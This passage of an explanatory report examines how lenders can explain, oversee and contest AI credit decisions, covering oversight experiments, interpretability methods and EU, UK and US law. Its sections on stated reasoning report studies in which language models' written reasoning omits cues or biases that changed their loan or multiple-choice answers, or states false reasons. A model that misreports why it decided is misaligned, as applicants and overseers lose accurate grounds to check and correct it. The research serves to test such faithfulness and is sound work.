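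The third document, ISO/IEC 12792, was published in November 2025, and Europe adopted it without changes. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025) describes it as a taxonomy, a common vocabulary for information about an AI system. The taxonomy sorts this information into four levels: the system's context, the system itself, the model and the data sets. A bank could use it as a checklist for questions to its vendor, such as which features the model extracts from the input or which uses the vendor rules out. But it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify who must receive which information, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

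### Experiments on catching a model's errors

All of these documents assume that better-informed people oversee a system better. To test this, researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the model is wrong, because overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
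| Wrong recommendations accepted | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 89 |
| Model errors caught | 4 | 1 |

The explanation makes the officer more accurate and a worse overseer. A vendor could truthfully advertise the rise from 84 to 89.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a preregistered 2025 experiment with 308 people, who answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Participants relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the answers included sources or the explanations contradicted themselves, because both gave people something to check.

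In an experiment closer to lending, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated by gender, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. The result shows that having a qualified person make the decision is not enough to correct a discriminatory model. It doesn't show that explanations would fail, because the experiment varied the advice but not the way the system explained it.

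In a more direct test in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues randomised 457 US hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients from short case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. These heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias, but the improvement of about 2 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) and might have been due to chance.

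Showing people how even a simple model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But those who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from odd features of the apartment. This weakens the argument that a points table makes oversight easy, since a table can help an officer understand a model without helping the officer notice when it is wrong.

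Explanations help in some tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the mazes were hard, explanations made people less likely to rely on the AI's wrong answers, because following the route highlighted in the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. Fok and Weld (2023) argued that explanations improve the joint performance of a person and an AI mainly when they let the person verify the AI's answer.

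That seems the best account of these mixed results. A credit officer can verify whether the late payment belongs to this applicant if the screen shows the entry alongside the name and address on the credit report, but no explanation lets the officer verify that the applicant will default in two years. A lender should therefore expect explanations to help officers catch wrong data, and to help much less when the model's prediction is wrong.

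### Whether an informed overseer is an effective one

The experiments suggest that an overseer's receipt of an explanation is weak evidence that oversight was effective. The overseer may not have read it, may have read it and trusted the model more, or may have spotted the error but not dared to act on it. Article 14's wording encourages the inference from explanation to effective oversight because it requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but overseers can be fully aware of a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that effective safeguards will require further empirical research on how people and AI interact.

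A defender of the AI Act could fairly reply that nobody expects explanations to work alone. Overseers also need training, time and authority, and Article 26(2) requires most of this. An experiment that shows a heat map to strangers on the internet is weak evidence of how an officer with ten years' experience would use one under a supervisor who rewards careful disagreement.

But each of these also needs testing. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases with a language model's advice. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, while those whose advice had no deliberate errors scored 84.9%. No untrained doctors took part, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it didn't eliminate it.

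It is easier to give officers more time, though this costs money. An officer who handles 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. The order of work also matters. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as having people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so a bank that chooses software based on its officers' preferences may well choose a less effective design.

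Authority is the hardest to document. A policy can allow officers to disagree with the model while the bank's bonus scheme penalises them for every default on a loan the model would have refused. An officer who wrongly accepts a refusal faces no such penalty, because nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid. The US guidance is more realistic on this point because it covers whether people who challenge a model have the standing to change anything.

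*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. A lender can still test one part of this directly by adding files with known errors to the officers' normal queue, while making sure that no real applicant is affected. One such error might be a late payment that belongs to someone with a similar name. If the officers catch 12 of 40 errors, their detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 47%. The lender must also count how often the officers overturn correct recommendations, because an officer who rejects every recommendation would catch all 40 errors.

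The lender could run the test with and without the explanation screen, and again after training or with more time per file, to learn which of these affects the catch rate. The test can't measure whether officers notice wrong predictions about real people, since nobody knows whether someone who never received a loan would have repaid it. Even so, an inspector would learn more about the lender's oversight from a catch rate of 30% than from a record showing that officer 17 opened the explanation before clicking "confirm".

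## When a language model makes the judgement, its stated reasoning and interpretability findings

An officer who reviews a refusal from the points table can check four facts against a credit report. Suppose the lender now uses a language model for people with little credit history. The lender gives the model three months of bank statements and a letter from an applicant, a freelance translator who recently moved to the country. The model recommends refusal and writes that the applicant's income is irregular and the account was overdrawn twice. The officer can find both facts in the statements, but can't tell whether they led the model to recommend refusal.

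### Why there is no list of scored factors

The lender knew the four inputs of its points table before anyone applied. The language model instead receives several thousand tokens of text, turns each into a long list of numbers, and passes these through dozens of layers that mix information from different parts of the text. No step adds points for irregular income. Its output may depend on the size of the payments, the gaps between them, a client's name or the wording of the letter, and the combination may differ for the next applicant.

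This makes two legal requirements hard to apply. Under Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the system scored, but this system doesn't score factors. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The lender can describe the procedure, since it chose the documents and wrote the instructions. But an instruction such as "assess whether the applicant can repay" doesn't show which principles the model applied.

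For a language model, attribution methods still produce scores, but the scores are for individual words. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes language models that help underwriters with small-business loans. LIME, SHAP and a third method generate heat maps of the financial reports, marking words that favoured rejection in red and words that favoured funding in green. A heat map of the translator's letter might colour "overdrawn" red, but that alone wouldn't give a reason for the decision. Deleting "not" from "my account is not usually overdrawn" reverses the claim, so a method that deletes words one by one partly measures the effect of sentences the applicant never wrote. Someone at the lender would also have to group the words into factors, and the grouping could change which factor ranks first.

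Some of the principles behind a model's decisions are visible only across many cases. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model classified applicants for home-equity credit without any training examples. Half of the people in the test set were at risk, but the model gave that label to 81%. It could have given a plausible reason for each at-risk label, but part of the true explanation was that it labelled most people that way.

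### Planting a cue to test the stated reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If this text were faithful, the lender could take its reasons from there. The usual test works like this:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that favours another answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is (A).
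3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the influence of the cue.

If a cue changes the model's answer on 200 questions and the model acknowledges the cue on 50 of them, its acknowledgement rate is 25%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Claude therefore left the cue unacknowledged in 75% of the answers that the cue changed, not in 75% of all its answers. The DeepSeek figure has proved hard to reproduce, and newer models follow wrong cues less often, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to current models.

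Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using the same six kinds of cue. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all models, the reasoning acknowledged the user's opinion in 53.9% of cases but acknowledged a cue that relied on consistency in only 35.5%.

Language models often acknowledge a cue in their reasoning but not in their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had influenced one of 12 models. The model acknowledged the cue only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A lender that stores only the final recommendation would lose most of these acknowledgements. Several developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the lender may have no full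 text to store.

The rates also depend on who or what judges the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young argues from such differences that faithfulness, as these tests report it, is not an objective property of a model. A vendor that advertises "90% faithful reasoning" would also need to publish which cues and judge it used.

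### Raw documents and loan applications

Most of these cues were in the question itself, whereas the translator's model gets its information from documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or from a tool call. The researchers counted how often the reasoning behind answers that followed the user's views recorded the decision to follow them.

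All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when it was raw material. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The experiment tested flattery of the user's opinions rather than credit decisions. But bank statements retrieved by software are also raw material from a tool, and every model's reasoning was least complete for that combination.

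*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested loan decisions by giving up to 2,500 synthetic applications to seven models from 2025. The applications came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. The paper counted a feature as an unmentioned influence if the approval rates differed significantly and the reasoning cited the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

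| Model | Change in the application | Change in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English | +4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion instead of majority religion | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female instead of male applicant | +2.8 |

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The reasoning never cited religion. These effects are small, and the researchers warn that some edits may have changed more than the intended feature. But a difference of 4.4 percentage points based on tone of voice means 44 more approvals per 1,000 applications, and the 44 people who would miss out couldn't learn this from their refusals.

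The lender can run the same test on the translator's case. It rewrites the letter in formal, fluent English and leaves every figure unchanged. Since the output can vary between runs, it runs the model 20 times on each version. If the model recommends refusal 14 times with the original letter and 6 times with the rewritten one, the wording probably mattered, even if irregular income is the only factor in its stated reasoning.

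### Incomplete reasons and false ones

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to reading these results as proof of unfaithfulness. It argues that an explanation in words has to leave out most of the computation, so a missing cue may show only that the explanation is incomplete. In the paper's 2026 version, much of the reasoning that failed the cue test was faithful by other measures, including more than half of it for some models. When models had more room to reason, they mentioned the cue much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Cues that the reasoning never mentioned could still affect the answer through that reasoning.

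This is a fair correction for research on how models reason, but it helps a lender less, because a US creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the tone of the letter decided the case, a notice that lists only irregular income is wrong, whether researchers call the model's stated reasoning unfaithful or incomplete. Omitting a factor is legally harmless only if the factor was minor, and the stated reasoning doesn't show whether it was.

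Stated reasons can also be false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between several short profiles and explain what was missing from one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints named something that was in the profile. In a loan case, the equivalent error would be a letter telling the translator that no proof of address was enclosed when it was on page two.

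Where the complaint was correct, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked the model again, using an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control. In a run with three models and four profiles, the fact moved the choice towards the rejected profile more often than the control did. When only one of the two additions had this effect, it was the fact about 3.6 times as often as the control. The result did not hold for a second set of models or with six profiles. The method suits credit decisions well because it needs no judge, but the applicant's real file must not be changed.

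Readers' ratings can't replace tests of whether an explanation matches the model's computation, because people who see only the text can't judge that. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) trained a model to approve or refuse mortgages and explain its decisions. Underwriters and consumers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model for clarity, trust and relevance to risk. Their ratings are useful for making explanations intelligible.

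### How researchers look inside a model

Interpretability research examines the model's internal computation. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers think models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes the list of numbers *x* at some point inside the model and rebuilds it as *x̂* from a large stock of features, only a few of which should be active at once. In a simple version, training minimises

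‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. Suppose the state (3, 1) is common. The autoencoder could rebuild it from two features, one for each number, with strengths of 3 and 1, which total 4. A single feature that points in the direction of (3, 1) would need a strength of only √10, or about 3.2, so training favours the single feature. A person or another model then labels the feature based on the texts that activate it, for example as "overdraft".

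A feature's label is an interpretation, and good scores don't guarantee that the features are the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting values preserved the model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran six benchmarks on a random projection, which has learned nothing. The projection scored well below trained autoencoders but still reached about 0.74 on two of the benchmarks, which a casual reader could mistake for a weak success.

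Attribution graphs connect features into an account of one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the blocks inside the model that process each token's information.
2. They put it in place of those blocks, which gives a "replacement model" made of labelled features.
3. For one prompt, they add a correction for the remaining errors and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output.
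4. They calculate each feature's direct effect on later features and on the output, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. If "overdraft" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards "refuse", it contributes 1.2.
5. They remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.
6. They strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

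In one example, the prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the model has to complete its acronym after the N. The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and then to the output "DAG".

### How much of the behaviour these methods cover

Without the correction in step 3, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it. With the correction, the outputs match perfectly, but this doesn't show that both versions compute them the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rely on the interventions in step 6, whose results were generally consistent with the graphs but deviated in some cases.

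The graphs don't show why attention moved information from one token to another. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no visible influence, and the researchers suspect that it acts through attention. In a credit case, the graphs could leave out why the model used information about one overdraft in May but not about three months of punctual rent.

A graph also explains only one token. The translator's refusal might follow 2,000 tokens of reasoning, each with its own graph, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party notes on the method, estimates that it gives satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. The notes call the method suitable for exploration but not for analysing cases in bulk, which a lender would need to do because it has to explain every refusal.

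Newer work reduces the manual effort. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that earlier graphs depended on people inspecting examples and labelling features ad hoc. Their system groups and describes the features automatically, and they used it to find a group responsible for harmful advice in a small Llama model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected steps of a model's reasoning to look for discrepancies between the written reasoning and the model's computation. This method might eventually help an auditor choose which refusals to examine.

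Causal interventions give the strongest evidence of the three. Suppose an auditor suppresses a feature labelled "irregular income", and the probability of refusal falls from 86% to 43%. The feature clearly affected this output. But if it also responds to foreign company names, the label omits the more important half of the finding. To check for this, the auditor would have to test the feature on files with irregular income and domestic clients, and on files with regular income and foreign clients.

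### Two analysts and one model

A finding in a legal file should not depend on which analyst produced it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether findings about circuits, sets of connections that supposedly produce a particular behaviour, meet this standard. It used GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name.

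Mahale varied seven choices that analysts must make, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect, and used only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV, for example, that the behaviour depends on many components in the early layers.

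Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of results) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) located it in the late layers. Even when both combinations used the same measure of the effect, which was the most influential choice, they disagreed 59.4% of the time. Circuits of the same size agreed more often than random ones did, so the circuits were not random.

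Mahale also derived statements for an affected person under Article 86. The simplest version had two possible results, which accounted for 72.9% and 27.1% of the defensible analyses. The probability that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is therefore 39.5% (2 × 0.729 × 0.271). Mahale proposes filing evidence only if one statement accounts for at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the defensible analyses, depending on the tolerance, but none of the statements reached 80%.

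The percentages come from one small 2019 model on one task, so they may not apply to a modern model or to attribution graphs. The proposed criterion is still useful because a provider could apply it to its own system before filing anything, and a standards body could adopt it without deciding which interpretability method is best.

### The five questions

| Question | Stated reasoning | Interpretability finding |
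|---|---|---|
| Who receives it? | Officers and applicants can read it | Specialists, until someone puts it into words |
| What does it describe? | One decision | One output, or one type of behaviour across many inputs |
| When must it exist? | At the time of the decision, since a later run may produce different text | It can wait, if the lender has kept the exact input and the model |
| How accurate is it? | It can leave out a decisive influence or state a false one | It approximates the computation, leaves parts out and depends on the analyst's settings |
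| Who can check it? | Anyone who can rerun the model with edited documents | Only someone with access to the model's internals |

The model's stated reasoning for a single decision suggests possible reasons that the lender can test. If the lender removes both overdrafts from a copy of the statements and the model then consistently recommends approval, the lender can truthfully tell the translator that the refusal depended on the overdrafts. The test is the evidence for this, not the model's text. But the lender can test only the influences it thinks of. It could try all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no factors, whereas a letter can vary in too many ways to test them all. No current method lets the lender show that its list of principal reasons is complete.

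That is a good reason not to let a language model make the final decision in US lending. In the EU, a court might accept the lender's description of the procedure, the documents and the tested changes as an explanation, but the lender would still struggle to show that these were the principles actually applied.

Interpretability findings can't fill the gap today. A graph of the model's decision to refuse the translator would be incomplete even if someone managed to interpret it, and a lender that rents its model over the internet usually can't produce one.

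Technical documentation is a better place for both kinds of evidence. Paired tests on thousands of applications can support a claim such as "a formal tone raised approvals by 4.4 points in our test set". A causal intervention can support an equally narrow claim if the documentation records the settings and the result holds under reasonable changes to them. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic, but neither kind of evidence supports a general statement of how the model decides. The provider has to describe the training, the instructions and the tests instead.

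### The legal standing of such findings

Neither EU nor US law specifically names chains of thought or circuits as valid evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) observes that regulations require transparent outcomes but don't specify the method. It names CFPB guidance from 2023 as the most technically specific example, but that guidance is one of the two circulars withdrawn in 2025.

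Researchers mostly treat the legal use of interpretability as a future possibility. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists helping to enforce the GDPR's right to an explanation among the more speculative applications. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that using these methods to support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms is "currently largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

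The 2026 US guidance on model risk comes closest to official recognition by mentioning interpretability measures, but it doesn't cover generative AI and so doesn't apply to the translator's case. In the EU, Annex IV also requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret a system's output. A provider could describe an interpretability tool there, but the description wouldn't establish that the tool's findings are correct.

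For AI agents that take many steps, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's reasoning. This seems right for lending too. For example, if the model received the wrong person's statements, a record of its inputs would settle the dispute, but its reasoning text could not.

### Letting the model extract and a rule decide

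The lender can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to read the documents and fill in a form. A simple rule then decides from the form alone.

Researchers have built several versions of this design. In *Rule Forest* (2025), a language model turns text into answers to many yes-or-no questions, and a vote with equal weights produces the prediction. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features*, a language model repeatedly revises a set of written criteria. For the home-equity data, this produced a table of numerical thresholds that a credit officer can check against a report and dispute. The table's predictions stayed balanced between the two groups, while the model that judged applicants directly put 81% in one. This result is encouraging, but the applicants' data came from credit reports, not letters, so it was a better test of the deciding than of the extracting.

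With this design, the law's phrases again correspond to identifiable parts of the system. The factors actually scored are the entries on the form, and the principle actually applied is the rule. The lender can replay the decision from the stored form, calculate counterfactuals and test its list of reasons against every combination of entries.

What stays opaque is how the model filled in the form. For the translator, it might look like this:

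| Entry on the form | Model's answer | Source passage | What an officer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days overdrawn in three months | 2 | Statement entries for 4 and 19 May | The exact number |
| Lowest monthly income | €1,350 | Three payments in June | The sum, and whether all three count as income |
| Is the income stable? | No | None | Very little |

The first entry needs no explanation, because the officer can count the days. The third still has the original problem, but confines it to one entry. The rule might add 3 points for unstable income, and the notice would accurately name that factor, but nobody could establish why the model answered "no". A lender should replace such questions with ones whose answers can be checked, for example by calculating income stability from the monthly totals.

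Even easy entries are sometimes wrong. If the model gets each of ten entries right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in 9.6% of applications (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Requiring a source passage for each entry makes mistakes easier to find, but an officer who checks only the quoted passages won't notice a payment that the model missed.

The form also loses information. The translator's letter may explain that a client paid late because of a bank strike, but the rule can't take this into account unless the form has an entry for it. A model that judged the whole letter might have approved the loan. The lender could have an officer review letters with unusual explanations, but a language model would probably have to decide which explanations are unusual.

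If a lender also has a language model write the refusal letter, the letter may leave out a reason for the refusal, even though the rule is now exact. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 models on this task, using rules for programs such as public housing and student aid. In one case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. The model's explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be refused again.

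In cases with several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one correct reason had this defect. The strongest commercial models did much better. In 92% to 99% of such cases, at least one change to the facts they cited would have reversed the decision. A language model that checked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, but a strong one that checked whether acting on them would work found the failures. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rule. In the translator's case, the lender's software would calculate the reasons and the changes that would have led to approval, and the language model would at most put them into readable sentences.

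The remaining risk is that the letter's style affects entries that should depend only on facts. The lender can check for this before using the system by running pairs of letters that state the same facts in different words and comparing the completed forms entry by entry. If the model records a lowest monthly income of €1,350 as €1,530 when the letter is formal, the lender knows which entry to fix, which it wouldn't if the system produced only a recommendation to refuse.

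## Contestability and what a person needs to challenge a decision

A letter that correctly explains why a loan was refused does not change the refusal. To get it changed, the applicant needs a ground for objecting, evidence for it, and someone who is required to review the case.

### Four kinds of challenge

People who want a different result may be asking for quite different things, and each needs its own evidence:

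| What the applicant wants | Example | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| To correct a false input | "My card utilisation was 71%, not 91%." | The recorded value, its source and a card statement |
| To show that the lender misapplied its rule | "Your limit for high utilisation is 80%, but you counted my 78% as high." | The rule in force that day, the model version and a replay |
| To have the rule itself changed | "A short history shouldn't count against people who have just moved here." | The list of inputs, error rates by group, the results of alternative rules and the lender's justification |
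| To get a different result next time, known as recourse | "What should I change before I apply again?" | Changes the applicant can actually make, and how long the answer will hold |

Someone who asks for recourse accepts the refusal for now, which can be expensive if the refusal rests on an error. Suppose the applicant owes €3,550 on a card with a €5,000 limit, but the credit agency has mistyped the debt as €4,550. A lender that offers only recourse would recommend paying off €550, when the applicant only needs the record corrected.

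### A wrong entry that the notice didn't mention

Correcting the one wrong digit in the balance gives a utilisation of 71%, so the score falls to 5.5 and the model approves the loan.

But the lender's two-reason notice, based on Shapley values, listed only the delinquency and the inquiries. An applicant who checked both and found them correct would reasonably give up.

A list of the recorded inputs would have prevented this, because most people know roughly how much they owe, and it requires no explanation of the model. If a model has 200 inputs, the lender could mark those where a plausible correction would reverse the refusal. Its software can find them by changing inputs one at a time. It should also try combinations, because correcting either the late payment or the inquiries alone would not reverse this refusal, but correcting both would.

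The reviewer then has to choose which model version to rerun. If the lender has since lowered its refusal threshold to 5, an applicant with the corrected score of 5.5 would be approved under the old version but refused under the new one. The old version is fairer, since the applicant would have received the loan if the data had been right.

### What the law lets people demand

| Law | Does it cover decisions that a person made with a system's help? | What the affected person can demand |
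|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Generally not | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes | An explanation, a chance to give their view and a review of the decision |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Reasons, a review, and correction or compensation if the decision infringed their rights |
| AI Act | Yes, for many high-risk systems | An explanation; anyone can also complain to an authority |
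| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not if the human involvement was meaningful | Information, a chance to give their view, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes | An investigation of the disputed entry in the credit report |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Yes, if the system materially influenced the decision | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
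| California's privacy regulations | Not if the human involvement passes a three-part test | A way to opt out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

The AI Act gives no general right to a new decision. An authority that receives a complaint may act against the system, but it doesn't have to reopen the complainant's case.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a company justifies a fully automated decision by the needs of a contract or by the person's explicit consent. If national or EU law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain its own safeguards. In CK's case, the CJEU held that the main purpose of explaining an automated decision is to let people use the rights in Article 22(3), and that they can't fully do so without first understanding the reasons. A lender should therefore explain its decision before expecting the person to object.

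The GDPR doesn't specify what the reviewer must examine or when the decision has to change. An officer who glances at the 9.5 and confirms it might claim to have intervened. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) sets out the components of meaningful human involvement in a decision and treats them as relevant when somebody requests intervention afterwards.

### The two new EU directives

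The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), fills a large gap in the GDPR. Its review right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer confirm each score. A lender that refuses an application must also tell the applicant about the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. It must document and keep the information behind the assessment, so the reviewer has a record to examine. But Article 18, which sets out these duties, gives no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different person to carry it out.

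Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as delivery services, only a human may suspend or terminate someone's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. National courts can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. These protections would all help a refused loan applicant too.

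The directive requires the platform to correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". Read literally, this period could end before the worker has asked for a review.

The deadlines for both directives have passed, but some member states missed them. The consumer credit rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225*, but Spain had not passed its reform by then, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports. The deadline for platform work was 2 December, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that all but four member states missed it. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which Haász (2026) names in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their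 country has written it into national law, so someone refused credit in Spain may still depend on the GDPR.

A right of review also assumes that people notice a decision. A freelancer on an online marketplace may see only that invitations from clients are gradually declining. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful ranking decisions clearly enough to challenge them. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each, but a worker can't tell from a general list whether or when their own ranking fell.

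### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. Companies now have more legal grounds for making significant decisions fully automatically, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. But the safeguards now cover all such decisions, not just those based on a contract or consent. They still don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved, so a bank might add an officer to the process and then argue that its applicants have lost the right to contest the decision.

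### Credit-report disputes and the new state laws in the US

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an applicant refused because of a credit report has 60 days to request a free copy. If the applicant disputes an entry, the credit agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. If the applicant asks, it must also notify lenders who received the report in the past six months.

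The lender doesn't have to act on that notification. The applicant can get the balance corrected to 3,550 and still have no loan, because no federal rule requires the lender to run the application again. Most people would reapply, possibly at a worse interest rate.

Colorado's law goes further from 1 January 2027, unless the pending lawsuit delays it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets consumers correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a person review and reconsider the decision. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. For the refused loan, the primary evidence would be the card statement rather than the score.

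Consumers can't demand the correction of opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can correct the 91% figure but not the 9.5 score, although the score should change once the lender runs the model on the corrected figure. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, describes a duty to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan. The statute approaches this less directly, by requiring the lender to provide instructions for requesting personal data and a process for finding out its categories and sources. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out that banks can't avoid the correction right through the usual exemption for data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law.

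Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights. The detailed rules were still an interim draft in October 2026, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least a year's delay. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", so a lender that mishandles one request to correct a card balance probably faces little risk of enforcement.

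California's regulations take effect on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must either let people opt out of automated decision-making or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Consumers can also learn the parameters and the output in their own case, which is more than Colorado promises. The regulations cover lending decisions, but the state's privacy law exempts data that fall under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Those data include most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant, so a refused borrower may get very little from these rules.

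### Comparing similar cases

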